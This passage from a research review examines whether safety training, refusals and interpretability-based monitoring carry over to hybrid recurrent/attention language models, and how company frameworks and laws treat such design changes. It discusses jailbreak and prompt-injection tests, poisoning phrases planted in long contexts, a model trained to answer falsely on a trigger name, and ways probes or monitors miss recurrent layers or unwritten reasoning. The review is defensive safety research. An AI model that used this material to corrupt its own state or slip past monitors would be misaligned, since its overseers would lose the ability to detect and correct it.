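The same paper says that persona alignment can survive conversion "essentially for free". But a persona is much easier to keep than a habit of refusing, and the project appears to have trained the persona after conversion. If so, the result shows that a converted model can learn a persona, but not that earlier training survives. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) has a similar limitation, because it also gave its converted hybrids preference training and judged the steps by chat quality.

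None of these results is a refusal rate before and after conversion, and the question seems to be unmeasured. It would be cheap to answer:

1. Take a Transformer with safety training and measure its refusals of harmful and harmless requests.
2. Convert one copy to a hybrid, using training text without refusals.
3. Train another copy on the same text without changing its layers.
4. Measure both copies again.

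The unconverted copy is essential because further training can weaken refusals even if the layers don't change. Only weakening beyond that seen in the copy would be due to the conversion.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are the closest existing pair for a matched test at a useful size. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't considered what the change of architecture means for safety, and suggest it as future work. Anyone could start by sending both models the same harmful requests. The pair isn't perfectly matched, because Ai2 also changed the mid-training data, the batch size and the handling of token positions.

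The same preference training changed Olmo 3's and the hybrid's scores by quite different amounts. On the reasoning test BBH, Olmo 3 rose from 51.0 to 69.3, while the hybrid rose only from 47.3 to 57.3. On the chat test AlpacaEval, the hybrid gained more, rising from 25.6 to 56.3 while Olmo 3 rose from 21.8 to 43.3. Developers often teach refusals during this stage, so the same safety data might also produce different refusal rates. Some of the gap may come from software, since the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under the wrong serving settings.

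A decisive test would need the following:

- **Three designs:** full attention, a hybrid, and a Transformer in which most layers see only recent tokens. The last one would show whether a failure comes from recurrence or just from having fewer layers that can read early text. All three need the same data, size, position method and post-training.
- **Repeated training:** as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates, a single model of each design isn't enough. If refusal rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs of each design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points, but would usually miss a gap of 3.
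- **Equal ability:** Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. Testers should therefore also use an earlier version of the hybrid that is as capable as the finished Transformer.
- **Room to move:** clean scores should be around 80%, so that a model can get noticeably better or worse. Pythia and SmolLM3 show what goes wrong at the two extremes.
- **Fair attacks:** each model should face the same amount of effort by attackers. Phrases developed only against the hybrid would make it look weaker.
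- **Identical serving:** the same software for all models, with the recurrent state stored at 32 bits to avoid rounding errors.

The tests should cover refusals on short prompts, prompt injection, and obedience to a rule at the start of a long text. In the long texts, testers would insert a poisoning phrase, a harmless phrase of the same length, or neither. The main result would be how much more a poisoning phrase harms the hybrid than the Transformer, calculated in the same way as for Jamba and the Llamas.

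The models from Ai2's smaller experiments would be a good starting point. Ai2 trained Transformers, Mamba-2 hybrids and Gated DeltaNet hybrids with up to a billion parameters on identical data. The models would need instruction and safety training, which costs much less at that size, and they may be too weak for realistic agent tasks. But they would allow enough repeated runs to tell whether an effect exists and whether it differs between Mamba-2 and the delta rule.

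If a hybrid proved more vulnerable, testers could look for the cause by saving the recurrent states just before the poisoning phrase and restoring them just after it, leaving the KV cache unchanged. If the hybrid then followed the rule again, the damage must have been in the recurrent states. If it still failed, the attention layers must be passing on the effect of the phrase, and the same attack could work on an ordinary Transformer.

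## Whether interpretability tools work on recurrent layers

To find out whether a poisoning phrase damaged a recurrent state, researchers need tools that can read and change a hybrid's internals. Tools that read the residual stream work on recurrent and hybrid models with few changes. Tools that read attention weights cover only a hybrid's attention layers, and tools for the recurrent state are new and have worked mainly on small models. The main danger for safety work is that a tool can produce a plausible result from the attention layers while missing what the recurrent layers did.

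### What each tool reads

A linear probe detects something, such as a harmful request, by multiplying each number in the residual stream by a learned weight and adding up the results. A steering vector changes behaviour instead of detecting it. Researchers average the model's activity on examples that show a behaviour, subtract the average on examples that don't, and add the difference back while the model runs:

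v = mean(x | behaviour) − mean(x | no behaviour), then x′ = x + c v

The constant c sets the strength, and a negative c weakens the behaviour.

The tuned lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into a next-token prediction, so researchers can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as Chinese text.

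All four tools can run on a hybrid because it has a residual stream, as a transformer does. Attention maps show softmax weights, which a recurrent layer doesn't have, but researchers can calculate a substitute from the A, B and C of the recurrence. The factor C_i (A_i A_(i-1) … A_(j+1)) B_j measures how strongly token j affects the output at token i. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds a matrix of this kind for Mamba. This matrix is harder to read than an attention map because the factors can be negative and don't sum to one. In a delta-rule layer, a later token with a similar key can also cancel an earlier token's contribution.

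The recurrent state has no counterpart in a Transformer. It mixes contributions from all the tokens read so far, whereas each KV cache entry belongs to a known token. In one Mamba-2 layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the state holds two million numbers, 256 times as many as the residual stream has at each token. A probe on the whole state would need a weight for each number, and with a few thousand labelled examples it could easily learn chance patterns in the data.

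*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, warns that many Transformer techniques don't apply directly to recurrent models. It lists questions that earlier Transformer studies did not address, including how recurrent states store information and how to trace cause and effect across their updates.

### Steering and probing Mamba

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three interpretability tools developed for Transformers on models with no attention layers. The tuned lens worked on Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and on RWKV, another recurrent design. As in Transformers, its predictions improved steadily with depth.

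The researchers also trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob" and right ones when it contained "Alice". Probes trained only on easy Alice prompts transferred to hard Bob prompts, where they identified the correct answers with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Such a probe could help reveal that a model is giving an answer that it internally represents as false.

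Steering had weaker effects, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and at most 0.2 in BTLM, a Transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data. At this size, steering barely affected refusal or sycophancy. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, it affected both behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2. Recurrence may not be the reason. Llama 2's chat version had extensive safety training, while RWKV had been trained only on a general chat dataset, so RWKV may have had less refusal behaviour to steer.

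Paulo and colleagues also introduced state steering, which adds a vector to the recurrent state. Adding the vector once, just before the answer, made RWKV tell a story in French about a dog. Steering both the state and the residual stream had only slightly more effect than steering one of them, perhaps because a change to the residual stream soon changes the state too.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues (2026) used steering to make models more capable. They found a bottleneck in layer 20 of Mamba-130M and multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5. Applying the same procedure to seven recurrent models raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%.

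There are reasons to be cautious about that average. The procedure amplified 590 of the layer's 768 components, which is a lot for something described as a bottleneck. For the smallest Mamba, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% but a largest gain of 17.5%, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. It also reports the most improvement on IFEval, an instruction-following test, but in a separate IFEval comparison, steering layer 20 only matched the unsteered score of 72.5%. None of the six benchmarks measures refusals, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the method would work on very large models.

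### Probing for harmful requests

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports the most direct safety test. It compares two Transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) with two purely recurrent models (Falcon-Mamba-7B and RWKV-6) and one hybrid (Zamba2-7B, which has attention at 13 of its 81 layers).

A probe trained on Llama to detect harmful requests separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 in both Falcon-Mamba and Zamba2, after a rotation was used to line up Llama's activations with each model's. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can't create a distinction that the other model lacks.

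Part of that perfect score comes from easy test prompts. When the researchers held out the hardest category of requests, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. Both did much worse, but their scores were close, which is good evidence that the two models represent harm in similar ways.

Steering needed more care because the result depended on where researchers measured the steering direction. They can measure it in the change that a layer adds to the residual stream or in the stream's running sum. On Falcon-Mamba, a direction from the layer's change cut the success rate of a common jailbreak from 98% to 5%. A direction from the running sum made the model produce repetitive, broken text at the strengths tested. Where the researchers added a good direction made no difference. Mistral showed a similar pattern, so recurrence is not the cause. Anyone who moves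 a steering tool to a hybrid should still check where the tool measures its direction.

Steering at the Mamba outputs cut the success rate on Zamba2 from 31.7% to 5.0%, and steering at the attention outputs cut it to zero. But steering added no protection beyond the detector's, since giving a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked equally well. Unlike the other models' detectors, Zamba2's fired on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Extra training fixed this at the attention outputs but not at the Mamba outputs.

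### Which layers control a hybrid's behaviour

In Zamba2, the outputs of the Mamba layers mainly controlled refusals. When Bosco and Srinivasan intervened only at the attention outputs, the effect was too small to be conclusive. Zamba2 is one hybrid with few attention layers, so the balance between the two layer types could be different in a model such as Qwen3.5.

Learning from examples in the prompt seems to work the other way round. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Mamba, Mamba-2 and the hybrids Zamba2 and Hymba. They averaged each head's output over prompts containing worked examples of a task, which gave a "function vector" for each head. Adding the vectors from the most important heads to the model's activations on a prompt without examples shows whether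 those heads encode the task.

In both hybrids, vectors from attention heads clearly raised scores on factual tasks, such as naming a country's capital, while vectors from Mamba heads helped only slightly. Zamba2 has 6 × 32 = 192 attention heads and 37 × 64 = 2,368 Mamba-2 heads, so most of the effect came from 7.5% of the heads. On tasks that depend on understanding a passage, steering the Mamba heads lowered scores.

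Steering hardly affected the purely recurrent Mamba-2, although the model can learn from examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that it does so through a different mechanism. Their method was designed for attention heads and uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss computation that Mamba-2 carries out gradually over the earlier tokens.

#### How recurrent layers direct attention

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that attention and recurrent layers work together even on a simple lookup. They gave released Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a list of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value paired with one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, one attention layer makes the first successful lookup, and the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determine what it looks up.

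The researchers showed this with two prompts that had the same list but different questions. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of those three layers from the first prompt to the second, and let the model finish the second. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Copying the states of two earlier groups of recurrent layers had no effect.

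The researchers also tested the query and the keys separately. The attention layer chose the right entry only about half the time when they calculated the query without the three recurrent layers, but it always chose correctly when they calculated the keys without those layers. The recurrent layers therefore mainly determined what attention searched for.

An attention map of this model would show that it attended to the mango entry, but not what caused it to do so. Attention layers may also be only a partial backup for information lost from recurrent memory. A safety rule may remain unchanged in the KV cache, but the model needs the right query to retrieve it, and recurrent layers help build that query. A corrupted recurrent state might therefore direct attention to the wrong place even when the full text is available. This remains a hypothesis because Zeng and colleagues used short prompts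 and no safety rules.

With the three layers switched off, Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question correctly on the main prompt format, because later attention layers recovered the answer from weaker signals. But replacing the layers' outputs with those from another prompt changed the answer in 99% of cases. A researcher who only switched the layers off could have wrongly concluded that they didn't matter. Since wrong signals affected the answers more than missing ones, text that plants a misleading target might also do more harm than text that erases the state.

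The two recurrent designs, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, appear to perform the same function in this task. The researchers replaced the corresponding Mamba-2 layers in the 7B Granite model with Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers, using linear maps to connect them. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they removed the Mamba-2 layers without replacing them.

### When there is more than one right answer

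Researchers often locate a behaviour by finding the heads that respond most strongly to a particular input and calling them the circuit responsible. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied how Mamba-2 treats boundary tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, and found that this method can mislead.

One method selected heads whose gates opened specifically at the start token, where the gate is the step size Δ that sets how strongly a token updates the state. Another selected the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Silencing the first set raised the prediction error on the opening tokens by 1.70 nats more than silencing random heads did, and silencing the second raised it by 2.40 nats more. These differences make the correct token about 5 and 11 times less likely than it is when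 random heads are silenced.

The shared heads did not explain the overlap in effect, because in every comparison at least one set still mattered without them. Either method alone would have produced a convincing circuit, but a safety monitor built on it would have missed other heads that could affect the same behaviour.

Intervening on the gate itself had little effect. Changing the part of the gate that depends on the input moved the error by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the same heads' outputs moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gate change was milder than shutting the gate completely, because it left a learned constant in place. But Bosco and Srinivasan found something similar in Falcon-Mamba. Holding the gate constant left refusals unchanged even though a probe could detect harmful requests from the gate with an AUROC of 0.95, so a signal that is easy to detect may have little control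 over what the model does.

This problem did not appear in the original Mamba or in four Pythia Transformers. Jiang and Zhang suspect that the cause is Mamba-2's single gate for each head, which forces many channels to share one setting. If they are right, Gated DeltaNet should have the same problem, because it also uses one fading rate per head, and Kimi Delta Attention should have less of it, because each key channel has its own rate. Their study did not include hybrids. As a check that takes little effort, they recommend locating the behaviour with a second method and then silencing the heads that only one of the methods found.

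### Sparse autoencoders for recurrent models

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used SAEs to ask whether Mamba and a Transformer learn the same features. They ran Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and looked for the closest match in Pythia to each of Mamba's 12,288 features. The measure of a match was

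J = tokens on which both features fire / tokens on which at least one fires

They counted a pair as aligned if J was above 0.35, and reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features passed.

That figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The best match in the study had a J of only 0.41. If two features each fire on 100 tokens, a J of 0.41 means they share about 58 of them, and a J of 0.35 means about 52. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the scores and had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that each fired on 52% of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. Good SAE features fire much less often, but a comparison with random pairs is needed to rule out chance. Pythia's dictionary was also nearly three times as large, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a good match.

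Bosco and Srinivasan's transferred probe is better evidence that the two architectures represent some things similarly, because it made correct predictions in the second model and the researchers compared it with shuffled controls.

#### Tools for released hybrids

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides pretrained SAEs for three attention-only Qwen3 models and four Qwen3.5 hybrids (2, 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters), with a separate SAE for every layer. The team reports that almost none of the SAEs had many unused features. Extreme activations, which can disrupt SAE training, appeared most often in two of the attention-only models. Neither result suggests that hybrids are harder to train SAEs on.

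*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares public SAE collections and notes that the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries cover only the residual stream, while those for Google's Gemma models also cover the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. With *Qwen-Scope*, a researcher can see the residual stream after a Gated DeltaNet layer has contributed to it, but can't inspect what remains in the layer's state. A rule that is stored in the state but hasn't yet been used might leave no trace in the current token's features.

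The 27B model is probably the most useful of the four hybrids for studying refusals, because the team trained that model's dictionaries on its instruction-tuned version. The team trained the other three models' dictionaries on base versions, which have not gone through the stage where developers usually teach refusals. The report's two worked examples of steering, removing stray Chinese text and imitating classical Chinese, use attention-only Qwen3 models.

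In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built an SAE for the recurrent state. For each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer multiplies a key by a value to form a 128 by 128 grid of numbers, then adds that grid to its state. An ordinary dictionary entry for the grid would need 16,384 numbers. Young instead built each entry from two lists of 128 numbers, so it needs only 256 and has the same structure as a real update.

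To test the dictionary, Young deleted the model's update at one token, put the best dictionary entry in its place and let the model continue. The replacement counted as a success if the final prediction was closer to the original prediction than it was after deletion alone.

| Model | Replacement better than deletion | Positions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.4% | 4,851 |
| Mamba-2-370M | 88.1% | 2,500 |
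| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% | 600 |

The method worked well on the two small models and no better than chance on the larger one. The 4B dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the 0.8B one, so poor training doesn't explain the failure. Young's explanation is that accurate reconstruction and useful replacement become separate goals as models grow. Beating deletion is also a modest standard, because a replacement that meets it can still change the prediction a good deal.

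Steering the state partly worked at 4B. Strengthening features linked to the ends of sentences cut line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random features didn't reduce them. Steering another layer to control proper nouns failed. When Young repeated the SAE training from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the features closely matched those from the first run. A safety team therefore could not assume that a feature it had learned to monitor would reappear if the SAE was retrained.

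Young and Zeng and colleagues have both released their code, so other researchers can now read or alter recurrent states in real hybrids:

| Tool | Hybrids covered | What it reads or changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5, 2B to 35B | Residual stream, every layer |
| Young | Mainly Qwen3.5-0.8B, some tests on 4B and 27B | State updates in selected heads |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 35B; Granite 4.0, 1B and 7B | Recurrent layers' outputs and states |

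None of the three covers Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron 3 or Kimi K3. An SAE is specific to the model and layer it was trained on, so researchers can't simply load a Qwen SAE into Nemotron.

### What carries over to the largest hybrids

Kimi K3 has 80 times as many parameters as the largest hybrid in these experiments, and most of the others had 9 billion or fewer. The evidence is strongest for residual-stream probes, which have worked across several architectures and depend on a part that hybrids share with Transformers. It is much weaker for tools that read the state, since Young's replacement test already failed at 4 billion parameters.

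A model's size can also change where a behaviour is located. In Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues could redirect lookups by changing a single group of recurrent layers. In the 27B model no single group was enough, but changing five groups together redirected 98% of answers. In the 35B mixture-of-experts model, changing three groups together redirected 75%. Searching for a single sufficient group would have failed in both larger models.

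Mixture-of-experts layers, which Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest Qwen3.5 model and Kimi K3 all use, also make the effects of an edit harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that altering an activation can change which experts the model selects in later layers. If a researcher edits a recurrent state and the answer changes, they have to work out how much of the change came directly from the edit and how much from the switch of experts.

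Kimi K3 also departs from the plain residual stream, because its Attention Residuals mix earlier outputs with weights that vary with the input. Researchers who train a probe on K3 therefore have to specify which mixture it reads, and a steering vector added at one point could reach later layers at different strengths. Results from Qwen3.5 don't establish that probes work on K3, though they may well.

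#### Safety research on attention heads

Some safety research looks for refusal in attention heads. For example, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) traces much of the refusal behaviour of two Llama models to a small number of heads, but acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the feed-forward layers.

On a hybrid, the same search through attention heads would also leave out the recurrent layers. In Qwen3.5-397B, it would cover only a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens. It would still return a ranked list of heads, but the list would not show whether a component outside the search had a stronger influence. In Zamba2, it would have missed the layers where control over refusals was concentrated.

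A head near the top of the list could also owe its rank to earlier computation. If recurrent layers build the query, as in the lookup task, the attention head may only carry out the search that the query specifies. Monitoring that head would reveal that the model had not attended to a safety rule, but repairing the head might not help, because the fault would be in the query.

Researchers can extend the search to recurrent layers using existing methods, because these layers add their outputs to the residual stream just as attention layers do, so the same analysis can rank both. They would then need to replace the outputs with ones from a different prompt as well as switch them off, since switching off the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B did not reveal their importance. Qwen3.5-27B would be a good model to start with because it is an instruction-trained hybrid with public SAEs for every layer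 and a published map of which recurrent layers guide its lookups.

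## What company frameworks and laws require when a design changes

A developer that replaces attention layers with recurrent ones usually has no specific duty to reassess the model's safety. Company frameworks mostly call for a new assessment when a model gains a dangerous ability or a set time has passed, and the laws of California and New York apply above a certain amount of training computation. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a rule under which a change of architecture alone can lead to a new assessment.

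### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as the current version. It requires new analysis in three situations:

1. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest of its internal ones.
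2. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
3. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Suppose Anthropic rebuilt Claude with mostly recurrent layers and it scored the same as before. Releasing it would not meet the second condition. The third might apply if Anthropic used the model internally and judged it riskier, for example because its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Otherwise Anthropic could wait until the next Risk Report to cover the new design. A report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not be covered for about seven months. The system card Anthropic publishes with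 a new model would provide some of the information sooner.

An older version of Anthropic's policy had a rule, since dropped, that took some account of architecture through efficiency. From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. Effective compute is raw computation multiplied by gains in efficiency, so a model trained with twice the computation, on an architecture that used it twice as efficiently, would have reached the fourfold trigger.

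Anthropic's framework does have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Faster progress from better layers would therefore count only if AI had plausibly done much of the work behind it.

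*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, does not count that model as having met the threshold, though Anthropic calls the assessment uncertain. A capability trigger can thus take effect before any released model has that capability.

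A design change could weaken the arguments in a Risk Report more than it affects the publication schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, among other things, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable if the new models resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. If they had a different kind of memory, or could do more reasoning without writing it down, the earlier experience would be weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation for size, since capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.

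### Who may learn the architecture

Anthropic can remove technical details of its models from the public version of a Risk Report to protect its intellectual property, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Outside reviewers receive nearly all of it, but Anthropic forbids them to publish confidential information, such as "model architecture, cost, or size".

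A reviewer could therefore know that a future Claude was a hybrid and believe that this weakened one of Anthropic's arguments, but be unable to explain why in public. They could still report that a redaction was material to their disagreement. The policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can also request one.

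The evaluation group METR reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR calls the review "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

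METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to its chief executive's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wants these evaluators to have access like that of employees, and would make them one of five elements of a frontier AI law, along with risk assessments, audits, limits on self-improving AI and a slower pace of development. Unlike someone who only reads a finished report, an embedded evaluator could presumably find out which layers a model has and ask for a test of them.

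### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a risk threshold in one of these areas. OpenAI adds a capability to the list only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

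If a hybrid forgot its instructions in long conversations, the problem would almost certainly not meet these criteria, because it is a defect rather than a dangerous ability. OpenAI would have to find it through ordinary product testing. There is a stronger case for addressing unwritten reasoning under the framework, because it could weaken the monitoring OpenAI relies on to contain a capable model.

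The framework can work quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, without needing to know whether data, size, training or layers had produced any such capabilities.

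In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. It covers subjects including model reporting, loss of control and incident response. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing severe risks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels. Google assesses a frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. For deception, the framework proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard, but says this will no longer be enough once a model can do the relevant reasoning in ways a monitor can't follow. A recurrent design that made unwritten reasoning easier would bring that point closer, so the framework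 covers such a design through its effect on what the model can do.

NVIDIA's framework rates a model by its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Under those criteria, the Mamba-2 layers in Nemotron would affect the model's rating only through what they allow it to do.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and AI21

Stanford CRFM found no published threshold at which Alibaba would delay a release of Qwen3. Alibaba Cloud has since contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an international report that Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the World Internet Conference. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends that developers set such capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous abilities before deployment. The report does not represent the position of any contributor, so it isn't a commitment by Alibaba.

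Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for parameters or training computation. They also want developers to remain able to roll back or shut down a system. Developers of downloadable hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 give up most of that ability when they publish the weights. If a test after release finds a problem, the developer can warn users but can't recall their copies.

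Moonshot tested K3's cyber abilities before releasing the weights, but it is unclear whether any result would have stopped the release. AI21 trained Jamba for safety using a code of conduct, which sets rules for a model's answers. This serves a different purpose from a framework for deciding when a model needs a new assessment.

### The EU code's rule on similar models

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU rules, however, treat architecture as a separate piece of information.

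Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document each model's architecture and number of parameters. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request, and to companies that build products on the model. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form has an entry for a general description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words and "a transformer architecture" as the example. A separate entry, with a recommended length of 100 words, covers the model's main design choices and goes only to authorities.

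A developer could mention recurrent layers within twenty words, but could also describe a hybrid as a "mixture-of-experts transformer" and leave them out. The form would be more useful for safety if it included a field for the number of layers of each type.

Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a report on each such model. The report describes the model's architecture at a high level and explains how the model differs from others the company has released. The company must update the report when it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds, for example after a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities. For the most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months.

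The code also allows a company to do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. In outline, the company has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
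3. The company knows of no difference, in architecture among other things, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

A hybrid with the same scores as an older Transformer from the same company meets the second condition. For the third, the company would have to consider whether the new layers could make the model harder to monitor or easier to manipulate. If it concluded that they foreseeably could, it would have to do the full assessment.

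This works like a weak design trigger. It depends on what the company knows, so a company that had never tested its recurrent layers could honestly report no known difference. Outside evidence is also so limited that two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same design.

### Computation thresholds and open models

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new covered model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it doesn't have to describe the architecture. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

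In that framework, a large company must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial. It could include a switch to recurrent layers among its criteria, but the law does not require that. The omission would seldom matter in practice, because a hybrid trained from scratch is a new model anyway. It matters most when a developer converts a finished Transformer into a hybrid and could present the result as an update.

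California regulators receive some information that the public does not. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* notes that frontier developers must assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and file quarterly summaries. As amended, New York's RAISE Act takes the same general approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

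A rule of thumb shows which hybrids these thresholds cover. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so for Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretraining comes to

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 operations

This training compute is about two-thirds of the EU threshold for systemic risk and a fifteenth of California's. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass the EU threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model, but would need about 160 trillion to pass California's. Reinforcement learning adds to the total. Even so, California's SB 53 probably covers none of the hybrids whose architecture is public. K3.1 Pro is the likeliest exception because of its extra training.

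| | EU, other general-purpose models | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Up to 10^25 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
| Must the public learn the architecture? | No | No | No |
| Does a regulator learn it? | On request | Yes, under the code | Not among the listed disclosures |
| Open-weight models | Exempt from documentation if weights and architecture are public | No exemption | No exemption |

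Under the EU exemption, a developer of a smaller open model avoids the paperwork only if it publishes information about the architecture. This has the sensible side effect of letting everyone learn what the regulator would have learned. But the exemption doesn't require safety results, so the developer of an open hybrid can qualify by publishing a detailed list of layers and no refusal rate, which is close to what Alibaba's card for Qwen3.5 contains.

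Computation thresholds also work poorly for efficient designs. Olmo Hybrid matched its Transformer counterpart's knowledge score with 49% fewer training tokens. If that saving held for large models, a hybrid could match a Transformer trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations while using about 9.7 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. The saving comes from one test of a small model, so the numbers are only illustrative. But developers adopt recurrent layers mainly for efficiency, and any real gain lets a model become more capable before the law applies to it.

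### What developers promise about interpretability

Anthropic has set the most ambitious goal. In April 2025, Amodei said that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The company's scaling policy sets a more modest plan for after the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic says it has now met. Under that plan, it will carry out systematic alignment assessments of Claude, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", and publish noteworthy findings.

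The plan names Claude but doesn't specify an architecture, layer type or method. One advantage is that it would cover any hybrid Claude automatically, but a probe on the residual stream could satisfy it even if nobody examined the recurrent state. Anthropic also describes what follows from its policy as plans, and says it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by dividing the networks into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has since moved to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress, and Anthropic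 uses them in its production monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

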